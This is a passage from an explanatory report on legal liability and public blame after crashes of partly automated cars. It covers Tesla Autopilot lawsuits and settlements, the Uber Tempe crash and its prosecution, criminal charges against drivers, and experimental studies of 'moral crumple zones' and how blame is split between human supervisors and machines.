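Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, writes that the ruling set up a trial in which Musk's promises would become evidence, but the order is more cautious. Chhabria decided only whether the family's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not find that Tesla had deceived anyone. Apart from the name Autopilot, the complaint also did not identify the statements Mendoza had relied on. To use any other statement, the family would have needed evidence that he relied on it, but he had died and could not testify.

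Bystanders have difficulty suing over a developer's marketing because the driver heard it and they did not. Judge Bloom dismissed the Key Largo victims' misrepresentation claim for that reason. A California judge ruled differently in the case of Jovani Maldonado, whose father's Ford was changing lanes when a Tesla on Autopilot hit it. According to Singleton Schreiber's *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, the judge held that jurors could decide whether the Tesla's driver had relied on Musk's claims, and that victims who were not themselves misled could sue. The firm represented the Maldonados and had reason to present the ruling as a landmark. Field (2025), in *Tesla Faces Fraud Claims Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, emphasizes the more technical point that the family filed its claims in time. If other courts adopt the rule as the firm describes it,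 a developer could be liable to a pedestrian for something it told a driver.

The same publicity also led to claims from people who lost only money. In May 2024 a federal judge let Tesla owners sue over promises of future self-driving, to the extent that they had relied on them, according to Carrier Management (2024). A similar complaint by investors failed in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the appeal judges understood Musk to mean that a driver using the technology is safer than a driver without it, which is a milder claim than the one Chhabria thought a buyer might have heard. Investors who allege fraud must also meet stricter rules on the detail in their complaints, so their defeat does not settle the question for injured drivers.

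### Drivers, passengers and bystanders

When fault is shared, how much a plaintiff can recover depends on who was hurt. According to Marquette Law School, a driver found 67% responsible, as McGee was, would recover nothing from Tesla in most states if suing over their own injuries.

California is one of the exceptions, and the Hsu, Lee, Huang and Mendoza cases all arose there. If a jury had put 67% of the fault for the fire-truck crash on Mendoza and 33% on Tesla, and had valued his family's loss at $20 million, the family would have received $6.6 million in California but nothing under Florida's current rule for negligence claims. His brother Caleb, a passenger, could have recovered at least Tesla's 33% share of his own losses under either rule. A driver's case is therefore worth more in California than in most states, which may help explain why Tesla settled with the Huang and Mendoza families.

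Walter Huang's case was also stronger than most drivers' because, as the NTSB found, Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane. Tesla could point to the game on Huang's phone, so a jury would have had to compare his inattention with Autopilot's earlier mistake. Tesla settled the day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

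Bystanders are harder for a developer to blame, but they still have to show that the system contributed to the harm. Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun, and a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes her death as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver.

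Tesla could have argued that an attentive driver might have crashed too, since the glare had already caused other crashes. But a careful driver who cannot see slows down. NHTSA later found that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect that its cameras were impaired until immediately before impact. If the same thing happened in Arizona, the system gave the driver almost no useful warning, though the driver could presumably see the glare without one. A jury would have had to weigh the system's failure against the driver's, but the case had settled by July 2026.

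### What settlements hide

Six of the eight cases in the table were settled on unpublished terms. A settlement does not require Tesla to admit a defect or the family to accept that the driver was careless. Even if the sums were public, they would not show how fault was divided, because they also reflect legal costs, the risk of punitive damages and how much each side wants to avoid a trial. By settling the Mendoza case, Tesla also avoided having jurors examine Musk's statements.

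Cases with an obvious answer tend to settle, and trials are most likely where the two sides disagree sharply about their chances, so the few cases that reach a jury are not a random sample. Suppose both sides expect a jury to award $10 million, and each would spend $1 million on the trial. The plaintiff would end up with $9 million and the developer would pay $11 million, so both do better by settling for any amount in between. If the plaintiff instead expects an award of $15 million and the developer expects one of $5 million, the plaintiff will want at least $14 million and the developer will offer no more than $6 million, so they will probably go to trial.

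Tesla's refusal of a $60 million offer before the Key Largo trial fits this pattern. Tesla won the Lee trial, which was also over a death, but Lambert overlooks it when he writes that Tesla lost badly the one time it did not settle a fatal case. Tesla may have fought the cases it expected to win and been wrong about one.

A rough calculation shows that the three verdicts are a poor guide to the average case, because six other cases settled. If each Tesla win counts as 0% and the Key Largo verdict as 33%, Tesla's average share of the fault across the three trials is 11%. The average across all nine cases would be 37% if juries would have put 50% of the fault on Tesla in each settled case, or 7% if they would have put 5% on it, and the public record is consistent with either figure.

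A crash that did not involve automation shows the same problem. In 2018 Barrett Riley crashed a Model S at 116 mph, after a Tesla technician had removed a speed limiter that Riley's parents had asked for. According to EVXL's *Tesla Settles Florida Teen Wrongful Death Case Hours Before Trial* (2026), a jury in the parents' lawsuit put 90% of the fault on Riley, 9% on his father and 1% on Tesla, whose share of the $10.5 million in damages was about $105,000. Another family sued over the same crash, and Tesla settled with them hours before trial in 2026. A second jury might have divided the fault very differently, but because that case settled, the only percentages on record are the first jury's.

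Lawsuits against other carmakers may also depend on different facts. Ford, for example, limits hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways and monitors the driver's eyes, so a plaintiff would have to show that those safeguards were too weak rather than missing. The name "BlueCruise" also suggests less capability than "Autopilot" does. But a plaintiff could point to Ford's choice not to have its cruise control slow for stationary vehicles at high speed.

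## Criminal charges against drivers and safety operators

After crashes of partly automated cars, American prosecutors have so far charged the person at the wheel, while families who sue usually name the carmaker. For example, after a 2019 crash in Gardena, California, killed two people, the driver pleaded no contest to manslaughter and Tesla settled a civil lawsuit.

### What prosecutors have to prove

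An ordinary lapse of attention can support a civil claim, but it is usually not enough for a serious criminal conviction. After a death on the road, a prosecutor normally has to prove recklessness or gross negligence. Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. A driver can be grossly negligent without noticing a risk, if any reasonable person would have noticed it and missing it fell far below ordinary care. The prosecutor also has to prove that the driver's conduct caused the death.

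Drivers fit these definitions much more easily than companies do. A driver is one identifiable person with a duty to control the car, and a camera may have filmed where they were looking. According to NHTSA, every state's law holds the human driver responsible (Krisher and Dazio, 2022). Software cannot have a guilty mind, and many people usually contribute to a company's decisions, each of whom may know only part of the risk.

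Criminal juries also do not divide fault. The Key Largo jurors could assign 33% of it to Tesla, but a criminal jury finds each defendant guilty or not guilty. A judge might give the driver a lighter sentence because of the developer's mistakes, but those mistakes rarely make the driver innocent, and convicting the driver doesn't clear the developer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running driving software that Uber had developed, and Uber was also the deployer. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat as the safety operator, employed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

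The table covers the last six seconds, based on data and video described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
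| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle; predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
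| 0.02 | Switched off when Vasquez took the wheel | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It first predicted a collision 4.4 seconds after first detecting her.

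Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and otherwise it slowed the car gradually. If the car had braked at 0.71 g, the most the software allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, the impact speed would have dropped from 39 mph to about 18 mph. The software as designed could not have slowed the car quite that much, because Uber also limited how abruptly it could brake.

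The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and ran the two systems together, so it could have overcome the technical obstacle earlier.

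### What Vasquez did and what Uber did

Vasquez looked down toward the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Records from her phone show that it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet used to log the car's behaviour, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. The cabin camera did not capture the phone, so the evidence that she was watching it comes from her gaze and the streaming records.

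The safety operator probably had time to prevent Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. At the car's speed, a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked firmly would have stopped about 80 feet short of Herzberg. In the dashcam video, Herzberg appears only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the video suggests.

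Uber's decisions made a lapse like this more likely. Until autumn 2017, it had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made logging simple enough and that the change let it run more cars. It had cabin video of its operators but rarely reviewed it, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, those reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban in less than a year, of whom Uber fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

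The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system, because of visual distraction by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture":

- It did not assess safety risks adequately.
- It did not supervise its operators effectively.
- It did not have adequate ways to deal with complacency.

The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

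### The charging decisions in Arizona

Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of March 4, 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but she gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

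The letter came more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Fortune (2019) notes that federal investigators had already disclosed that the braking had been disabled. They had not yet published their conclusions about Uber's safety culture, but those might not have changed Polk's mind, since a poor safety culture is not itself a crime.

On September 15, 2020, Vasquez was the only party facing a charge. The charge was negligent homicide, which Scripps News reports carried a minimum of one year in prison. On July 28, 2023, she instead pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). If she completed the term, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. By pleading guilty, Vasquez therefore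 admitted to recklessness, a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence, but prosecutors did not have to prove that she had caused Herzberg's death.

Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault belonged to the company.

### Gardena, Philadelphia and Katy

Unlike Vasquez, a trained employee testing an unfinished system, the limousine driver Kevin Aziz Riad was using a product that Tesla sold to the public. On December 29, 2019, Riad's Model S was on Autopilot when it left a freeway, ran a red light in Gardena at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

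Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio describe him as apparently the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partial automation. He faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 he pleaded no contest, which means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest and community service. Fortune (2023) reports that he was ordered to pay $23,000 in restitution in December, the month of Tesla's Autopilot recall.

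The victims' families also brought civil claims, and Tesla settled in September 2025. Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, thought both Tesla and Riad deserved harsher consequences, according to the Associated Press's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). Because Riad and Vasquez both took plea deals, no jury decided whether trusting the automation made either of them less guilty.

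In September 2024 police charged Dimple Patel over the BlueCruise crash that killed Aktilek Baktybekov and Tolobek Esenbekov on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The charges include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter and tampering with evidence (NBC Philadelphia, 2024). Patel's lawyer points out that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find that the intoxication caused the deaths (Associated Press, 2024), so the case could also test causation.

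That defence has some basis, because Ford's system was steering and did not brake for the stationary cars. But Patel was responsible for noticing that, and the NTSB found that she had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and steer away. If a sober driver would have done so, the impairment was still a cause of the deaths, even if the software also failed. Patel is presumed innocent, and no plea or verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

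In the newest case, Michael Butler is charged with manslaughter over a crash in Katy, Texas. Manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, so prosecutors have to show more than that the accelerator was fully pressed. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), investigators found that Butler had searched the internet for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors could use the searches to suggest that he overrode the software out of impatience.

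They do not prove that he was conscious when the pedal reached the floor. Medical tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he denied feeling ill earlier that day. This makes the collapse he described less likely but doesn't rule it out. A judge set bond at $150,000, and the charge still appears to be pending.

### Whether charging only the supervisor is unjust

None of these four prosecutions included the developer. The argument that this is unjust is easiest to make about Tempe:

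1. People who watch a reliable machine alone tend to stop watching, and Uber had reason to know it.
2. Uber made such a lapse more likely by removing the second operator and rarely checking on the one who remained.
3. Uber made the lapse more dangerous by disabling Volvo's braking and delaying its own.
4. Vasquez had no control over those decisions.
5. Anyone who shapes the conditions for a foreseeable death shares the blame for it.
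6. Criminal punishment should follow blame, so it is unjust to punish only Vasquez.

The first four premises are well supported. Vigilance research predicted the lapse, and Uber had already caught 18 operators with phones. Madeleine Clare Elish makes the fourth point about safety drivers in general in *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (MIT Technology Review, 2019).

The fifth premise is true of moral blame, but someone can share moral blame for a death without committing a crime. A manager who cuts staff to run more cars may have acted badly without being reckless or grossly negligent. The conclusion also helps Vasquez less than it seems to, because if Uber deserved punishment too, prosecutors could have corrected the injustice by charging Uber, and Vasquez would still have been guilty.

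The usual reply is that a supervisor who chose not to watch did wrong, even if others did too. Uber had trained Vasquez for three weeks, including practice with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and had told her not to use a phone. Operators said they routinely met real jaywalkers. Complacency can explain drifting attention, but it is a weaker excuse for having a television show playing from the start of a drive.

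*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly. That would be unreasonable if her job had been to wait for the alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. But Uber required its operators to watch the road throughout, with their hands hovering over the wheel, and an operator doing that would have had over five seconds to respond.

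The reply justifies convicting Vasquez of something, but not letting Uber off, because her guilt leaves open whether a senior person at Uber was also guilty. The jaywalking drills count against both Vasquez and Uber, since they show that Uber knew of a hazard its software could not handle and relied on a lone operator to deal with it. Probation was a reasonable way to recognise that Uber had made Vasquez's job harder, but it did not hold Uber to account.

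### What it would take to convict a developer

Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, a company is generally guilty of a crime such as manslaughter only if its directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. To prosecute Uber, the state would probably have needed to find a senior manager who knew that lone operators were likely to stop watching the road and kept the programme running anyway.

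Uber could have answered that it trained its operators, banned phones and fired people who used them. The NTSB also found that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk" of complacency, which weakens a case for recklessness because recklessness requires consciously taking a risk. If the failure was bad enough, the finding better fits criminal negligence, which was the basis of the original charge against Vasquez.

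A carmaker such as Tesla is less directly connected to a crash than Uber was, because it does not employ the driver. The Key Largo jury has come closest to finding a carmaker criminally at fault, because it awarded punitive damages under a Florida test that draws on the law of manslaughter. But the standard of proof was lower than in a criminal trial, and Tesla has appealed.

Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over the design of the Pinto, which had a vulnerable fuel tank, after three young women died in one. A jury acquitted the company in 1980. False statements are easier to prove, and in 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted giving federal investigators a false report about a crash in which its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The charge was for the false report, not the pedestrian's injuries, and the government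 deferred the prosecution, so Cruise was not convicted. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have convicted a developer over a death or injury in a crash of a partly automated or self-driving car.

Courts elsewhere do convict companies over fatal accidents. On September 28, 2026, a Paris court found the Spanish airline Swiftair guilty of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed all 116 people on board, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports. Swiftair owned and operated the aircraft but did not design it, so its role is most comparable to Uber's as an employer of safety operators. The court fined Swiftair 225,000 euros, less than 2,000 euros per death, twelve years after the crash.

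## Do people blame the supervisor too much?

In Tempe, Gardena, Philadelphia and Katy, prosecutors charged the person at the wheel and not the developer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that outcomes like this follow a pattern much older than self-driving cars. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish suggests that a person who works with an automated system can end up protecting the system in a similar way. When it fails, people blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

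The underlying problem is that as designers automate a task, control spreads to software, engineers and managers, but responsibility stays with the operator. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On March 28, 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally stopped the water in one of the plant's cooling circuits. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away, and backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps,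 and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage left out people who had shaped the operators' choices, including the control room's designers and the managers, who knew that the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks and kept the reactor running.

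Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and the flight computer no longer protected the plane from stalling. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back.

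French investigators listed the plane's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

Flight 447 is a weaker example of a mismatch than Three Mile Island, where the operators were acting on wrong information. Elish concedes that the Flight 447 pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. They were still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the trouble began.

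Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the cause. The Therac-25 also failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on the Airbus largely worked as designed. This last difference counts against drivers, because the NTSB's chairman said in 2017 that Autopilot had also largely worked as designed.

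Three accidents are too few to show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Elish also wrote about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and did not address legal liability.

### Pilots and autopilots

The concept builds on Elish and Tim Hwang's earlier research into twentieth-century lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary of a conference version of the argument, this history shows that the law and the public kept focusing on human responsibility as automation took over more of the flying.

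A US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover from a compliant autopilot goes badly, only the pilot can formally be at fault.

There are good reasons for making the pilot responsible. A crew needs to know who has the final say, and Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Airline pilots are also trained professionals, and when one is blamed for a crash, the airline usually pays the damages. A driver using partial automation carries much the same responsibility with far less training and no airline to pay for their mistakes.

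### Three claims about blame

Discussions of moral crumple zones often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- People blame supervisors more than they blame the machine or its developer. An experiment can test this by describing the same mistake and changing only who made it.
- Supervisors get more blame than they deserve. Testing this also requires a standard for what they deserve, such as whether a careful person could have prevented the harm.
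- Companies design systems so that supervisors will take the blame. This requires evidence of what the designers intended, which usually means internal documents or testimony.

Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others. For example, a safety operator who watches television at work may get most of the blame and deserve it.

### When the human and the machine both fail

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five online studies of fatal crashes. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the most important scenario, the car is heading for a pedestrian, neither driver does anything, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

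When a human and a machine shared the driving, participants blamed the human more in all five studies, but the gap varied a lot. It was 16.9 points in the first study, 17.5 in the second, and 3.6 when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. When the researchers presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article, the gap was 10.7 points, but it was only 2.6 when they repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That sample is the closest of the five to a jury pool, so 2.6 points is probably the best guide to what jurors think before they hear any evidence.

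*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants. The ratings combine answers about blame and causing the death.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Machine | Human (as with Autopilot) | 57.2 | 72.7 |
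| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A person supervising a machine received a blame rating of 72.7, about the same as a person supervising another person. The machine's rating was about 68 when both drivers were machines, but 57 when a human was supervising. The human supervisor therefore did not absorb the blame that the machine lost, contrary to what the crumple-zone image would suggest.

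In court, the percentages of fault have to total 100, so any blame taken off one party would shift to another. If we convert the ratings into shares, a person supervising a machine gets 56% of the fault, compared with 50% for a person supervising another person. If a bystander lost $10 million, a developer that pays only its own share would then owe $4.4 million instead of $5 million. If the supervisor suffered that loss instead, in a state that bars claims by anyone more than 50% at fault, the same shift would cut the award from $5 million to nothing. Even the national sample's ratings convert to about 51% for the human, enough to bar the claim. The conversion is rough because the participants weren't asked to divide a fixed total, but it shows that a small bias could greatly affect an injured driver's award.

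### Handoffs, and crashes that drivers could not avoid

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control to a person before the harm occurs. Thirty people read sixteen short crash reports and rated each on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"). The average was 12.5. For two other groups of thirty, the top of the scale was the AI's developers or the company that created it, and the averages were 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. The effect sizes ranged from 2.2 to 3.0, and researchers usually count 0.8 as large. Avery calls this tendency to blame the human "fumble bias".

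The samples were small, and calling the participants' judgments a "bias" assumes that they were wrong. In every report, the AI had told the person to take over before the crash. In some, the person had then been driving for half an hour or more, and blaming that driver seems fair. Participants also blamed drivers who had taken over only moments or minutes before the crash, which is more troubling. None of the sixteen reports had an average above 28.

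A second experiment, with 130 people, is a better test because it compared a human and an AI in the same role. In the scenario, a judge followed an adviser's recommendation and set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The defendant spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. On a scale from 0 (the judge's fault) to 100 (the adviser's), the average rating was 46.8 when the adviser was a human expert and 37.6 when it was an AI, so people blamed the judge more when the adviser was an AI. This effect is much smaller than the one for the car crashes, at about 0.4 compared with 2.2 to 3.0 on the same measure of effect size.

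Participants also rated the AI's moral capacity at 17.6 out of 100 and the human expert's at 50.5. The more moral capacity they saw in a party, the more fault they tended to assign to it. Avery infers that people look for someone capable of doing wrong, and the nearest such person is the one who received the handoff.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked more directly whether people make allowances for what a driver can do. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a crash. In all five, the car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately, but the driver fails to. In one version, the driver had been paying attention. In the other four, the driver had been using the car's screen or letting their mind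 wander, for either a short or a long time.

In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over, but did not shift any blame from them to the car or its manufacturer. They also blamed drivers about equally whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to look at the screen.

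Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car. That standard is too generous to some of these drivers. Someone who reads the news for several minutes has reduced their own ability, and the law does not excuse drunk drivers because alcohol slowed their reactions. The driver whose mind wanders is a stronger example of excessive blame, because mind-wandering is close to the inattention that automation induces. The attentive driver is a stronger example still, since a careful person might also have failed if the car gave too little warning.

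The researchers acknowledge that they described the distraction but didn't say outright that it made drivers less able to intervene, so some participants may have assumed there was enough time to do so. About four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, so they may not have known how hard it is to supervise one.

If people blame the supervisor too much out of ignorance, informing them should help. Avery repeated the bail experiment with 80 people and told half of them about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it, almost an even split. But the text clearly said that handoffs make people likely to fail, so participants may have guessed which answer the experimenter expected. In a trial, an expert witness would deliver the same message, and the developer's lawyers could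 challenge it.

### Studies in which the machine gets more blame

Other researchers have found the opposite. In a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, people were more likely to blame a semi-autonomous car's automation and manufacturer than its driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found that people judged human drivers' actions in crash dilemmas more morally permissible than those of autonomous vehicles.

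Edmond Awad worked both on the studies in which drivers got more blame and on one in which machines did, so rival research groups do not explain the conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared an automated vehicle with a human driving a car, whereas the studies in which drivers got more blame were about a human and a machine sharing one car. People can judge a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when a person supervises it. In the second study by Awad and Levine, a fully automated car got a rating of 75.6, while a car that made the same mistake under human supervision got 59.5.

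Blame also depends on whether only one party made a mistake. When a machine overrode a human who was driving safely and swerved into a pedestrian, participants in the first study gave the machine 83.9 and the human 19.3. When a human wrongly overrode a machine that was driving safely, the human got 86.9 and the machine 16.2. Liu's result would fit this pattern if the automation's mistake was the obvious one. With partial automation, however, the machine is rarely the only party at fault. Awad and colleagues point out that the supervisor's job is to correct the machine's errors, so a crash caused by the machine usually looks like a human failure too. A developer that keeps a human supervisor will therefore often benefit from the more lenient judgement.

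Acting seems to affect blame more than coming last, so the data only partly support the popular explanation that people blame whoever acted last. When neither driver acted, having the last chance to act changed the ratings by between minus 6.8 and plus 1.7 points across the five studies, with no consistent direction. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people saw whoever carried out a harmful plan as more of a cause of the harm. The human in Avery's crash reports had also acted, by taking the wheel.

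The wording of the question probably explains some of the remaining differences. On Avery's single scale, participants could not say that the driver and the developer were both badly at fault, because the highest rating for one was the lowest for the other. Separate ratings allow that answer, but Beckers and colleagues also used them and found a much larger gap than Awad and Levine did. The car in their study had explicitly asked the driver to take over, which may have made the driver's failure stand out. An experiment that changed only that request could test this explanation.

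### People who oversee AI

Research on other kinds of AI gives some support to the idea that humans absorb blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This finding is closer to what Elish describes than the car studies are, because people assigned more responsibility to the human.

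The opposite may be true of organisations. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed government authorities less for an administrative error if an AI had made the decision or helped with it. The authorities are deployers in this report's terms, so using AI might reduce the blame on a deployer while increasing the blame on the employee who works with it. However, the two studies differ in country and task, and neither directly compared blame for the employee with blame for the employer.

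How much blame a supervisor gets also depends on what the AI advised. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Ignoring a correct warning is worse than getting none, so the difference is partly fair. But jurors hear about the one warning that turned out to be right, and may not consider how many false alarms the radiologist had correctly dismissed.

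People who approve the actions of AI agents may be blamed less than drivers, because the agent usually carries out the action itself and people tend to see whoever does that as the greater cause. For example, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* describes an experiment that compared a case in which an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it, with a case in which the roles were swapped. Clicking "approve" lies somewhere between giving an order and carrying one out, so the result is only weak evidence of how jurors would treat an approver.

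Supervisors themselves divide responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants oversaw drones with an AI that left some of them all six possible actions in each critical situation and others only four, two or one. Those who felt less connected to the crash did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible, and judgements of the AI and its developer did not change as the options narrowed. Supervisors therefore seem to assign some of the responsibility to no one.

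A court cannot order an AI to pay, so it has to assign the AI's share of the fault to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the researchers remove the AI as an option. It calls the resulting risk "blame leakage" and relates it to the moral crumple zone. The AI's share could go to the developer, to the supervisor, or to an injured person who was using the system, and whoever receives it pays for the mistakes of the developer's product.

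### Whether companies plan for it

The evidence that companies deliberately use supervisors to absorb blame is much weaker. Elish cites a 2015 proposal by Tesla to have the car change lanes by itself only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. This could be a way to shift responsibility to the driver, but it could also be a sensible safety check, since it gives the driver a reason to look before the car moves. When Uber removed the second safety operator, it left one person to take the blame, but its stated reasons were practical.

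Autopilot's shutdown just before the Key Largo crash did not stop the jury from finding Tesla partly at fault, and carmakers now have to report fatal crashes even if the system shuts off at the last moment. So although the shutdown looks suspicious, it would have been a poor way to avoid responsibility.

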